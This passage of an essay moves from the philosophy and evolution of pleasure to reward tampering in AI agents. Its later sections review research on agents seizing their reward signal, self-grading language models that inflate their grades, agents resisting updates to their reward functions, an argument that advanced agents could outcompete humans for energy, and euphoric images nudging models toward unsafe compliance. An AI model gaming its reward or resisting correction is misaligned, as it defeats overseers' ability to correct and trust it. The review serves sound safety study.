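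Other objections to the argument are more basic. According to Goff, introspection doesn't seem to show that our conscious states are essentially causal, so Maya may not learn what a pain can do by attending to it. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* argues that the view works only if the self has causal powers too. Mørch worries that her own view conflicts with physicalism, because physics doesn't seem to describe any quality whose effects we could predict just from experiencing it.

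### The puzzle of psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, raise a different problem for Mørch. They grant that it's hard to conceive of pain making someone *try* to get more of it. But trying is mental, and natural selection can favor it only if the body moves too. They see no contradiction in a pain that directly puts out a candle on the other side of the world, or that makes particles in the brain swerve in ways that don't help anyone avoid the pain. So even if pleasure necessarily makes a creature try to pursue it, something else has to explain why the creature's body moves to match.

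They use the term *psychophysical harmony* for the fortunate ways in which feelings fit behaviour and the physical world. For example, an injury causes a brain state that makes you avoid whatever injured you, and that state also happens to hurt, which gives you a reason to avoid it. The laws connecting brains and feelings could conceivably have been reversed, so that we would cower from pleasures and happily inflict pain on the people we love.

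Evolution can explain why injuries cause the brain state behind avoidance, but not why that brain state hurts, because selection can't change the laws that connect brains with feelings. The usual evolutionary explanation of why food is pleasant therefore assumes that pleasure goes with pursuit. Even if the same brain state causes both, that doesn't explain why pleasure goes with pursuit rather than avoidance. Cutter and Crummett compare this to a machine that makes a high-pitched noise before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before it prints "LOUD". Some part inside the machine may cause both the noises and the words, but we would still wonder why the words describe the noises.

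Cutter and Crummett think the best explanation is that God, or something else that aims at value, arranged the laws. In their invented example, someone starts out thinking atheism is ten times as likely as theism, but harmony is 50 times as likely if theism is true. She should end up thinking theism is five times as likely as atheism. Adam Pautz, who finds the puzzle deeply troubling, replies that we might as well infer a God who loves cheese from all the cheese, or one who loves suffering from all the suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a God concerned only with cheese is a much more arbitrary hypothesis.

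It's unclear how lucky the harmony is. Mørch claims only that chance would produce a different pattern more often than not. A single law connecting pleasure with pursuit would be enough to explain why food, rest and warmth are all pleasant, so we shouldn't count them as three separate strokes of luck. Nobody has a principled way to say how probable that law was.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve God, is that pain is bad only because we are disposed to avoid it. If so, pain that we were disposed to pursue wouldn't be bad. Cutter and Crummett reply that a mind without a body could have exactly the same experience as someone being tortured, and that the experience would be just as bad even though the mind had no behaviour. A desire theorist such as Heathwood can agree, because the mind would still be averse to what it felt. But this leaves open why felt aversion goes with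 drawing back.

Another possibility is that sensations aren't good or bad to begin with. Infants might learn to experience whatever accompanies food as pleasant and whatever accompanies injury as unpleasant, so harmony would develop during each person's lifetime. This would help explain how people come to enjoy chillies. But newborn babies already react differently to sweet and bitter tastes, which leaves very little time for learning.

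### Why selection might not rely on pleasure alone

If pleasure does lead to pursuit, why would an animal have pleasure at all, rather than an instinct for each situation? Barlassina and Hayward offer what they call "a nice story", in which feelings let an animal discover solutions it didn't inherit. Simple creatures such as snails can manage with fixed responses, but a more complex body can be injured in almost endless ways, and no set of instincts could cover them all. An animal with a sprained ankle has to try different ways of walking until it finds one that feels less bad, and then keep to it.

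This explains why an animal would need some system of reward and punishment, but not why it has to feel the rewards. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015) points out that learning and reasoning seem possible without consciousness.

Even if pleasure is useful, selection might have given animals other motives as well. Sober and Wilson reject Butler's argument against psychological hedonism, but they make an evolutionary argument against hedonism in *Unto Others*. They compare three kinds of parent among animals whose young die without care. A hedonistic parent notices that its child is in danger, feels bad, and helps in order to feel better. An altruistic parent notices the danger and wants the child to be safe for the child's own sake. A pluralistic parent has both motives.

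Sober and Wilson ask whether each design would have been available to selection, how much energy it would use, and how reliably it would make parents help their children. They think availability and energy use don't favour hedonism. A hedonistic parent already needs beliefs about how its child is doing, and a creature with such beliefs could presumably have desires about the child too. But they think hedonism is less reliable because the parent has to feel bad before it helps. In an invented example, parents notice 90 of every 100 dangers, and noticing makes them feel bad enough to act nine times out of ten. Hedonistic parents will help 81 times, whereas parents whose concern follows directly from noticing will help 90 times. Hedonistic parents must also believe that helping is the best way to feel better, and they have no reason to stay if walking out of earshot of a crying child would work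 just as well.

Pluralistic parents have a backup motive. If each motive fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in a hundred. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection is unlikely to have made us pure hedonists.

My invented numbers would mislead if they hid an assumption, which is that noticing a danger always produces concern in the altruistic parent.

In reality, that step could fail as often as the step from noticing to feeling bad. The backup argument is stronger, but a hedonist could have a backup too, such as distress at a child's crying and delight at its smile. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that a hedonistic parent might be born with a fixed belief that helping will make it feel better. Experience couldn't overturn that belief, so the parent would never consider walking away. Selection also has to work with what animals already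 have, and making an existing system of pleasure and pain respond to offspring might have taken a smaller change than adding a new kind of desire.

Sober and Wilson show that selection for parental care gives us no reason to expect creatures that care ultimately about their own pleasure, even though pleasure is a useful guide, and that a mixture of motives would work at least as well. Their argument doesn't rule out psychological hedonism, but it removes one reason for believing it.

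### Three ways the tie could loosen

A *vestige* is a trait that outlasts its function. The eyes of blind cave fish are vestiges, and so are human goose bumps, which would warm us only if we had fur. Either pleasure or pursuit could similarly remain after the other has disappeared or stopped depending on it. The two could also stay linked but lead to the wrong things.

Pursuit could persist after pleasure fades. Researchers have observed this in some addicts, who still crave a drug after they stop enjoying it. Their craving results from changes within one person's life to a system that still works normally in most people, so it isn't an evolutionary vestige. The idea that a whole species could keep pursuing something it no longer enjoys is conjecture. For example, a species of monkey might once have enjoyed grooming and now groom without enjoying it, and the monkeys would look much the same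 to us.

*Pleasure could persist even if it no longer guides action.* The rats without dopamine come closest to this, but a poison put them in that state, and their reactions to sugar may not have involved any feeling. In healthy animals, vestigial pleasure is also conjecture. It might not last, because once a trait does nothing, mutations that damage it no longer harm the animal. It could survive, though, if the brain state that produces it had another use. James thought that consciousness is intense when we hesitate and minimal in habitual action, which suggests that feelings fade when there is nothing left to decide. But a pianist can play a piece from habit and enjoy it very much.

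A vestigial pleasure would be hard to find even if one existed, since nothing the animal did would reveal it. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, describes a general form of this problem: any evolutionary account of consciousness needs comparisons between species, and researchers don't agree on how to gather them. She also warns against *adaptationism*, the tendency to assume that traits exist because selection favoured them.

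*Pleasure could guide action towards things that no longer help.* This is very common. Sweetness once led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now it leads people to fizzy drinks. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives junk food, video games and sex with contraception as examples. Drugs are another, as long as people take them because they feel good. In these cases people still pursue what gives them pleasure, but the connection between pleasure and reproduction has changed. People may not mind this, since a couple using contraception, for example, are getting exactly what they want.

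### Why few animals live at the lever

Pleasure can lead animals to things that don't help them, as when Olds's rats stimulated themselves for hours at a time. Natural selection could explain why animals don't all spend their lives this way. Suppose that some foxes could produce the pleasure of a good meal by pressing a spot behind one ear. Foxes that pressed it all day would starve, or raise fewer cubs than their neighbours. Foxes that inherited a harder-to-reach spot, a pleasure that wore off sooner, or a weaker urge to press would leave more descendants. After enough generations, few foxes would press the spot for long.

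The Reducing Suffering essay suggests several barriers that now prevent most animals from rewarding themselves directly. Many don't know how. More sophisticated animals get some of their rewards from what they believe, but they can't choose their beliefs, so an animal running from a predator can't reward itself by believing it is safe. Boredom and satiety are also barriers. The tenth mouthful of food is worth less to the body than the first, and without some matching decline in reward, an animal might keep exploiting one source until it died of thirst or exhaustion.

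Caring about others can also deter an agent from wireheading. In the essay's example, a parent gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and each of her two children's happiness a weight of 0.5. Suppose a machine would raise her happiness by 10 points, but each child would lose 15 points from her absence. She would refuse, because the children's weighted loss of 15 exceeds her gain of 10. She would accept if the machine offered her 20 points. Concern for others therefore protects her only if it is strong enough relative to the happiness offered.

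Selection can produce such barriers only if the opportunity for self-stimulation recurs over many generations, animals that take it leave fewer offspring, and some animals are more tempted than others for inherited reasons. Electrodes and refined drugs are too recent for selection to have had this effect. James quotes the physiologist Adolf Fick, who said that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either be born hating it or have nerves that let them drink it safely. Selection also does little to prevent kinds of self-stimulation that barely reduce the number of offspring, such as daydreaming.

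Selection removes the tendency to neglect food and cubs, and it can do this without making an animal less happy. A fox that felt wonderful all day could do as well as any other, provided it still hunted. Its feelings couldn't guide it if they never changed, but they could if it felt wonderful while resting and even better when it caught a rabbit.

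## Does an agent trained by reward come to want the reward itself?

Natural selection would have had many generations to stop the imaginary foxes from pressing the spot behind the ear all day. An engineer who builds a learning machine has to think of such barriers herself. She rewards the machine for doing its job, usually by running a program that checks the results and sends back a number. A machine clever enough to find this program could change it instead of doing the job. Whether it would do so depends on the number's role in its choices.

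### What a reward does

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent chooses an action at each step, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because the algorithm multiplies them by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

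*Model-free* reinforcement learning algorithms work by trial and error. After the agent acts and receives a reward, the algorithm makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely in similar situations. A *model-based* agent also predicts what each action would lead to, and chooses by comparing the predictions.

Neither method requires the reward to feel good or automatically makes it the agent's goal. The algorithm selects for high reward, which textbooks often call the reinforcement learner's goal, but the resulting agent may pursue something else. Natural selection favoured foxes that left more cubs, yet a fox chasing a rabbit isn't trying to leave more cubs. In many systems the reward goes only to the learning algorithm and is never an input to the policy, so engineers can stop sending it after training without changing what the agent does.

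### A robot that can clean or tamper

Suppose a robot has ten steps to spend in a dirty room. Each step of cleaning pays 1. The robot can also tamper with the program that computes its reward, so that each step pays 10 while the floor stays dirty. (I have invented these numbers only in the sense that any others with the same order would do.)

A planner that maximises its future signal predicts how much signal each option would bring. Cleaning for ten steps would bring 10 and tampering would bring 100, so it tampers.

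A planner that judges futures by its present reward function makes the same predictions, including that the altered program would report 100. But its present function gives 1 for each step of cleaning and nothing for a high reading. Cleaning therefore scores 10 and tampering scores 0, so it cleans. It is no less intelligent than the planner that tampers, and it has no false beliefs.

A trial-and-error learner doesn't predict what tampering would bring. A robot that has only ever cleaned has never been rewarded for tampering, so training can't reinforce tampering, however large the reward would be. Suppose the robot estimates the reward for each action, starting at 1 for cleaning and 0 for tampering, and after each attempt moves that action's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. If tampering gives a reward of 10, a single accidental attempt raises its estimate to 5, and the robot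 prefers tampering from then on. If the chance of an accident is one in a hundred at each step, the robot has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten steps without one, but it will almost certainly have one within 1,000.

All of these robots would clean the floor if tampering were impossible, so their cleaning record doesn't show what they would do once they could reach the program.

### The case that capable agents will take over their reward

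Several theorists have argued that sufficiently capable agents would behave like the planner that tampers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power. They gave these agents a "delusion box" that let them change their own inputs at will, and compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge. LessWrong's *Delusion box* explains that the reward-seeker would use the box because it rates futures only by its inputs. It would replace them with whatever input indicates maximum reward, regardless of what happened outside.

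Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess-playing agent that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A more intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors so that they always report 1. Everitt and Hutter contrast this agent with a *utility agent*, which cares about the board. In their notation, the two agents choose the action *a* with the highest value of:

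Reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to reaching state *s* if it takes action *a*, and B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to receiving reward *r* in that state. The utility agent's formula uses the value of the state itself, *u(s)*, instead of *r*, so a false report of victory has no value to it. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Nozick's experience machine, which they say a reward agent would enter and a utility agent would not. By that test, most of the people who refused Nozick's offer resemble utility agents.

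Someone has to write down *u*, which is easy for chess but very hard for a task such as making people happy. Rewarding an agent when its results seem good is much easier, which is why engineers use rewards.

Africa and Ting prove that an agent that maximises the reward signal does better by tampering with it than by working honestly, if tampering always gives the maximum reward and honest work gives less on average. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work gives at most 0.8 on average, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward for each step of honest work, however much it discounts the future. The proof assumes that tampering is available in every state and always works. An agent that expected its owner to notice and switch it off might do better to keep working.

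An agent might also treat the reward only as evidence of what people want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this doesn't remove the problem. When the robot gets a reward for a clean floor, it could conclude that either the clean floor or the sending of the reward satisfied its owner. Everything it has observed fits both hypotheses. To test which is true, it would have to make the reward arrive while the floor was dirty, and the reward's arrival would fit the second hypothesis, which favours tampering. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute this hypothesis, so the agent has an incentive to intervene in its own reward.

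Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this sort would outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. An agent that wanted to secure its reward could always use more energy to make an interruption slightly less likely.

These arguments show what follows if an agent plans to maximise its signal, or gives real weight to the idea that the signal is what matters, but they don't show that training produces such an agent.

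### The case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim

Some AI alignment researchers think an agent trained by reward usually won't come to want the reward itself. They argue that when a reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to the rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, those processes are probably the ones that detect rubbish and move the arm. If nothing in the robot represented the reward, training had no thought about reward to strengthen. It then produces a robot that pursues tidy rooms, even though its designers describe it as a reward maximiser.

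Suppose this robot later becomes clever enough to understand its reward program. It could predict that tampering with the program would reinforce further tampering, and that it would end up neglecting the rubbish. Since it now pursues tidiness, it has a reason to leave the program alone. People can reason similarly when they refuse to try heroin because they expect to love it.

Training that selects agents for getting a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when the rubbish is in the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, then a robot that pursues reward, one that pursues tidiness and one that moves rubbish to red objects will all do equally well. Selection for high reward can't by itself explain why training would produce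 the first. Similarly, selection for reproduction didn't produce people who care mainly about spreading their genes.

This argument was originally about *policy-gradient* methods, which are model-free algorithms that directly adjust the probability of each action according to the rewards that followed it. Its defenders claim only that reward doesn't become an agent's main aim by default. They accept that AIXI would tamper with its reward signal, and that ordinary agents might acquire a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as some people seem to.

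Critics reply that capable agents will plan, and that planners often choose the action with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, searches for moves that lead to a win. The critics' argument is a good reason to expect agents to pursue what the reward function measures, but not yet a reason to expect tampering. A planner has to represent its own reward system before it can choose to tamper with it. AlphaZero's predictions cover only the game, so it can't consider changing the computer that keeps the score.

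Another reply is that a model-free algorithm can produce an agent that seeks reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and the experimenter sometimes swaps the rewards. A simple network with no record of its past rewards will learn to pull the lever that gives 1, and will keep pulling the same lever after a swap until further training slowly changes the habit. But if the network receives its recent rewards as an input and trains through many swaps, it can learn to change levers after a few failures. It will do this even if the experimenter freezes its connections to prevent further learning. So an algorithm that does not plan how to get reward can produce a network that uses information about reward to get more of it.

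This possibility is more pressing for language models. Their earlier training covers a great deal of text about people, tests and rewards, so they may already represent what will score well when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen that representation from the start. Also, if engineers train one model on tasks as different as mazes, sonnets and tax forms, a high score is one of the few things that success at all of them has in common. A general tendency to look for what scores well would help with every task, unlike a preference specific to one of them.

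I expect an agent to tamper with its reward system if it both represents that system and gives the reward signal weight in its plans. Ordinary training can produce agents with neither feature, and we need experiments to find out how often it produces agents with both.

### Removing the motive to tamper

Engineers can also try to design agents that have no motive to tamper, however capable they become. Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximise. Arrows show what can influence what. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. This is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from a decision, through the thing in question, to a reward, though such a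 path doesn't guarantee that the agent has the goal.

For a standard agent, one path runs from today's action, through tomorrow's reward function, to tomorrow's reward. The planner that tampers is using this path. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to remove it in 2007, which is to have the agent judge every future by its present reward function. If Sₜ is the state of the world at step *t* and Θₜ is the reward function in place then, the change is:

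Standard agent at step *k*: maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Present-function agent at step *k*: maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The only difference is the subscript on Θ. The standard agent can raise its total reward by changing Θₜ, but the present-function agent can't change Θₖ, because that function is already set when the agent chooses.

If the owner plans to reprogram the cleaning robot tomorrow to water the plants, the robot can predict that it will then stop cleaning. That would be a loss by its present reward function, so the robot still has a motive to prevent the update. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, even though it may not. Such an agent has no reason to resist the update or to cause one.

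A version of the grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates the designs. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Design | How the agent judges futures | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By whichever reward function will be in place | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
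| Present function, allowing for later changes | By its present function, expecting updates to change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present function, ignoring later changes | By its present function, as if this will govern all its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
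| Counterfactual | By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Works out that the user wants diamonds and collects them |

The last two designs let the agent prepare for corrections instead of ignoring them, but both have problems. A direct learner has to know how the user's feedback relates to what she wants, and if its designers get this wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should accept. It also has a motive to find out more about her wishes, which could in principle lead it to interrogate her by force. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made if the agent had followed the safe policy.

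Judging by the present function also doesn't help if the agent can give that function misleading input. Suppose the cleaning robot's function takes a camera image as its input. The robot could tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens, and its present function would return a high reward. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*. One remedy is to compute the reward from the robot's beliefs about the floor instead of from the image, since a robot that has just covered its lens should still believe the floor is dirty. But this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

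Everitt and Hutter propose a different check. Their agent uses rewards to learn what is valuable. For any action, it predicts both the reward it will receive and the reward an accurate signal would give, based on its beliefs about what is valuable. If the chess player rigs its sensors, it will be almost certain of receiving 1 but much less certain that the position on the board is worth 1. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions match. Everitt and Hutter prove that it will then choose according to its beliefs about what is valuable rather than the signal. Their proof covers a single action, and they leave open how to build an agent whose two predictions reliably match when its sensors are working.

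Everitt and colleagues' guarantees also depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail if other people can read the function, and the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. No design of this kind corrects a function that rewards the wrong thing.

### Language models that grade themselves

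Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and used a policy-gradient method. There were three conditions:

- In the control condition, an external measure of quality set the reward.
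- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The clearest results came from Llama's summaries. In the selfgrade condition, where the model's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition both were about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded the real quality by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, where the grades did not affect the reward. So the model already greatly overrated its summaries when it wasn't rewarded for high grades, and making the grade the reward widened the gap by roughly 0.37.

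Grade inflation was smaller on tasks with clearer right answers, such as the film reviews, where it was about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so tampering didn't always replace doing the task.

The models could have produced these results without wanting reward. They had to give a grade in every round, so they could hardly avoid trying high ones, and each high grade brought a high reward that made high grades more likely. In this way the models resemble the trial-and-error robot after its first accident. The method also reinforced the answer, so poor summaries followed by high grades became more likely too, which may partly explain why the summaries were so bad.

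More broadly, researchers have found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward.

### A reward that an agent can have enough of

Satiety helps to stop animals exploiting one source of pleasure for ever. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a similar limit would protect a machine. His simulated agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which paid up to 1. They also had three "needs", for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. An agent's total *drive*, D, was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step the agent received an extra reward equal to the fall in its drive:

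rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

hₜ stands for the three needs at step *t*. This reward is negative when the needs grow. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent therefore can't collect more than 0.75 from this reward, however often it relieves its needs.

Some agents could take an extra action that instantly reset all their needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they learned in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

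The agents could have earned more reward by working, so their behaviour doesn't show that they preferred satisfaction to work. Metoyer later checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that an agent could get at least 1.46 on every one by resetting its needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. The agents that failed typically got about 0.7. A planner that maximised reward would have used the reset and still finished the task.

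The failed agents kept choosing almost at random among seven actions rather than settling on the reset. In one setting they used the reset on about 6 per cent of steps, compared with the 14 per cent expected from completely random choice. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that an almost random agent with a reset already gets most of the available relief, and that these frequent small rewards mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. All 20 runs learned the task when each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but 17 still failed when the penalty was 0.01.

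Some agents without the reset fell into a different loop, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This craving-like loop brought an average total reward of −0.94, because the agents' other needs kept growing. Solving the task would have brought at least 0.97 on every layout that Metoyer checked. The experiments used small grid worlds and a single learning algorithm, and the loop didn't persist in the second task. Still, they show that an agent can get stuck on a source of reward without maximising reward.

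### Would a tampering robot be happy?

If reward were happiness, the robot that collected 100 would be ten times as happy as the one that collected 10. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an agent's happiness is instead the difference between how well things go and how well it expected them to go. At each step it is:

happiness = rₜ + γV(after) − V(before)

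V is the agent's estimate of the rewards still to come. The formula adds the reward the agent has just received to what it now expects, and subtracts what it expected before. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a small positive surprise, but she now expects far less from the future, so overall she is unhappy.

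Suppose the cleaning robot expects a total reward of 10 over its ten steps, without discounting, and discovers tampering on the first step. It receives 10 and now expects 90 more, so by this definition its happiness is 10 + 90 − 10 = 90. On the next step it receives 10 and expects 80 more, but it had already expected 90, so its happiness is 0. Its happiness stays at 0 until the end, although it still receives 10 at each step. A robot that knew about tampering from the start would collect 100 and have a happiness of 0 at every step. A robot that cleaned and always expected nothing would collect only 10 but have a happiness of 1 at every step.

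Maximising reward therefore doesn't maximise happiness in this sense. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent which knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does, much like the homeowner who has stopped noticing her sea view. An agent could try to stay happy by keeping its expectations low, but they point out that it wouldn't then act sensibly. They add that an agent which explicitly maximised its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

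Daswani and Leike compared their definition of happiness with data from a phone game in which 18,420 people made small gambles and rated their happiness. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, but predictions from the rewards alone did about as well, at 0.59. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made the two sets of predictions much the same.

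The definition seems to fit delight and disappointment better than happiness in general. If Ruth is sitting contentedly in the evening sun and everything is exactly as she expected, the formula gives her a happiness of zero.

Daswani and Leike have a good argument against equating happiness with reward. Engineers can add the same amount to every reward without changing the problem in any way that matters to the agent. If they subtract 11 from each of the robot's rewards, the reward for cleaning becomes −10 and the reward for tampering becomes −1, but over ten steps the robot has the same reasons as before to choose one or the other. It would be strange if this made a happy robot miserable. But Daswani and Leike also equate *pleasure* with reward, and the argument seems to count against that too, since the sign of a reward doesn't show whether a machine is enjoying itself.

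They set aside whether an agent consciously experiences its happiness. The other work on tampering also leaves this open, because it can explain tampering without any feeling. The planner tampers because a reward of 100 is more than a reward of 10, and the trial-and-error learner tampers because an earlier attempt raised its estimate of tampering's value. Tampering would be the pursuit of a feeling only if the reward made the agent feel something and that feeling was part of why it tampered. The rats with electrodes raised the same doubt, but pleasure was at least a plausible guess in a rat's brain. A machine might also have feelings unconnected to its reward, in which case even persistent tampering would not be evidence about them.

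## Do language models seek more of the states they report as good?

Unlike a cleaning robot, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce sentences about feelings. When a user shares good news, a model may reply that it is delighted. On its own, that reply is weak evidence that the model feels delight, because the model learned to write from text in which people describe how they feel. But researchers can compare a model's reports with its choices and its internal activity.

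Much of this research is about *functional valence*, which a state has if it plays the causal role of a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, whether or not anyone feels it. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains why researchers can study it without first settling whether models are conscious. A state's causal role is what causes it and what it does, and experiments can test both. On most accounts, a model isn't happy if nothing in it plays the role of pleasure, but finding something that does would leave open whether the model feels it.

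### Which experience made you happier?

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for functional valence in 56 models. They gave a model transcripts of two conversations, labelled as though it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". The model had to answer A or B. The transcripts covered more than 300 kinds of conversation, and other comparisons used images or audio clips. Separately, the models rated single experiences from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy).

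Ren and colleagues turned the choices into scores with a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each experience an average value μ and a spread σ. The chance of choosing A over B is then:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the two values into a probability. Suppose a creative conversation has an average of 1.3 and a dull one has −0.3, each with a spread of 1. The model should then choose the creative one about 87 per cent of the time.

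Choices alone only rank experiences, so even the top-ranked one could still be bad. Ren and colleagues therefore also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. On the scale the Center for AI Safety published, positive personal reflection scored +2.30, creative work +1.32 and tedious tasks −0.33. Conversations with users in crisis scored −1.34, and attempted jailbreaks, in which someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules, scored −1.63.

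The ratings and the choices correlated moderately, at an average of 0.47 across 42 models, and more strongly in more capable models. Ren and colleagues also trained simple statistical tools called *linear probes* to predict choices from the internal activity of 12 models. The probes were right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for scores fitted to the choices. So the choices reflect something fairly stable inside the models.

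It is less clear that this stable thing is a feeling. Ren and colleagues say they are measuring experienced utility, Kahneman's term for how an experience feels from moment to moment. But they ask about each conversation after it ends, which is closer to what Kahneman called remembered utility. The question also makes sense only if the model can be happy or sad, and a model that can't would still have to answer A or B. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that stated preferences matched behaviour well in some models, but that answers to questions about wellbeing were generally inconsistent when the researchers reworded the prompts.

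Choosing A or B afterwards is also different from acting to change something, so Ren and colleagues told models they could end a conversation at any point by calling a tool. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others.

Williams suggests another explanation, that models learn which requests are inappropriate. Judging a request inappropriate could make a model both end the conversation and say afterwards that it was sad. This fits the low scores for jailbreaks and requests for help with fraud. It fits less well with the low scores for tedious tasks and users in crisis, since a helpful model should deal with both. But a low score for those conversations doesn't show that the models tended to leave them.

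The tool also tests only half of the prolonging claim, because conversations continued unless the model stopped them, so a model in a good state had to do nothing to stay in it. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, summarise the result as models keeping good conversations open. But staying by default is compatible with having no inclination either way, as it was for Ruth on her bench. A better test would let the model extend a conversation that was about to end.

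### Images that beat a cure for cancer

Ren and colleagues also made inputs that models would prefer as strongly as possible, which they call *euphorics*. Some are texts, such as one made for Qwen 2.5 72B that lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter and just-baked bread. Others are images. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the research, the procedure starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels 500 times, each time to raise the model's preference for the image. In one model, the preference score rose from about −2 to about +4.5, passing that of the best natural image after roughly 75 adjustments. The finished image still looks like television static to a person, but models describe kittens, pandas and a smiling woman holding a baby when shown these images.

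When models ranked 30 images together with 644 short descriptions, they placed the euphoric images above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". The Center for AI Safety also reports that in contrived comparisons models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. This is weak support for the priority claim, because the researchers had trained the texts to win hypothetical comparisons, and those wins are little evidence of what a model would give up if its choice had real consequences.

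The procedure used only choices between A and B, but other measures changed too. The models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. Their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, so the images weren't simply confusing them. Ren and colleagues take these results as evidence that the measures have a common source. That source could be a good state, or it could be what the models take the images to show. A model that "sees" kittens and babies will probably write cheerfully about them and give a high rating, because cheerful words usually accompany such pictures.

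### Four options and a hundred rounds

The Center for AI Safety says that euphorics can cause "addiction-like behavior". In the main test, the model chose between four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to good natural images, one to poor natural images, and one to *dysphoric* images, which the researchers had optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely, seeing an image from the chosen group each time.

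According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked the euphoric option 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent. A model choosing at random would pick it about 25 times in 100 rounds.

In Fortune magazine, Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, described this as addiction at human-like levels, which is much more than the test showed. Unlike addicts, these models gave up nothing, since the other options led only to images they preferred less. Repeatedly choosing the option they liked best isn't in itself addiction.

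In a separate test, the researchers offered models a euphoric image as a reward for complying with an unsafe request, or threatened them with a dysphoric one. Compliance was highest with the reward and lowest with the threat, but the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. In these models, at least, the prospect of a euphoric image rarely outweighed the training to refuse.

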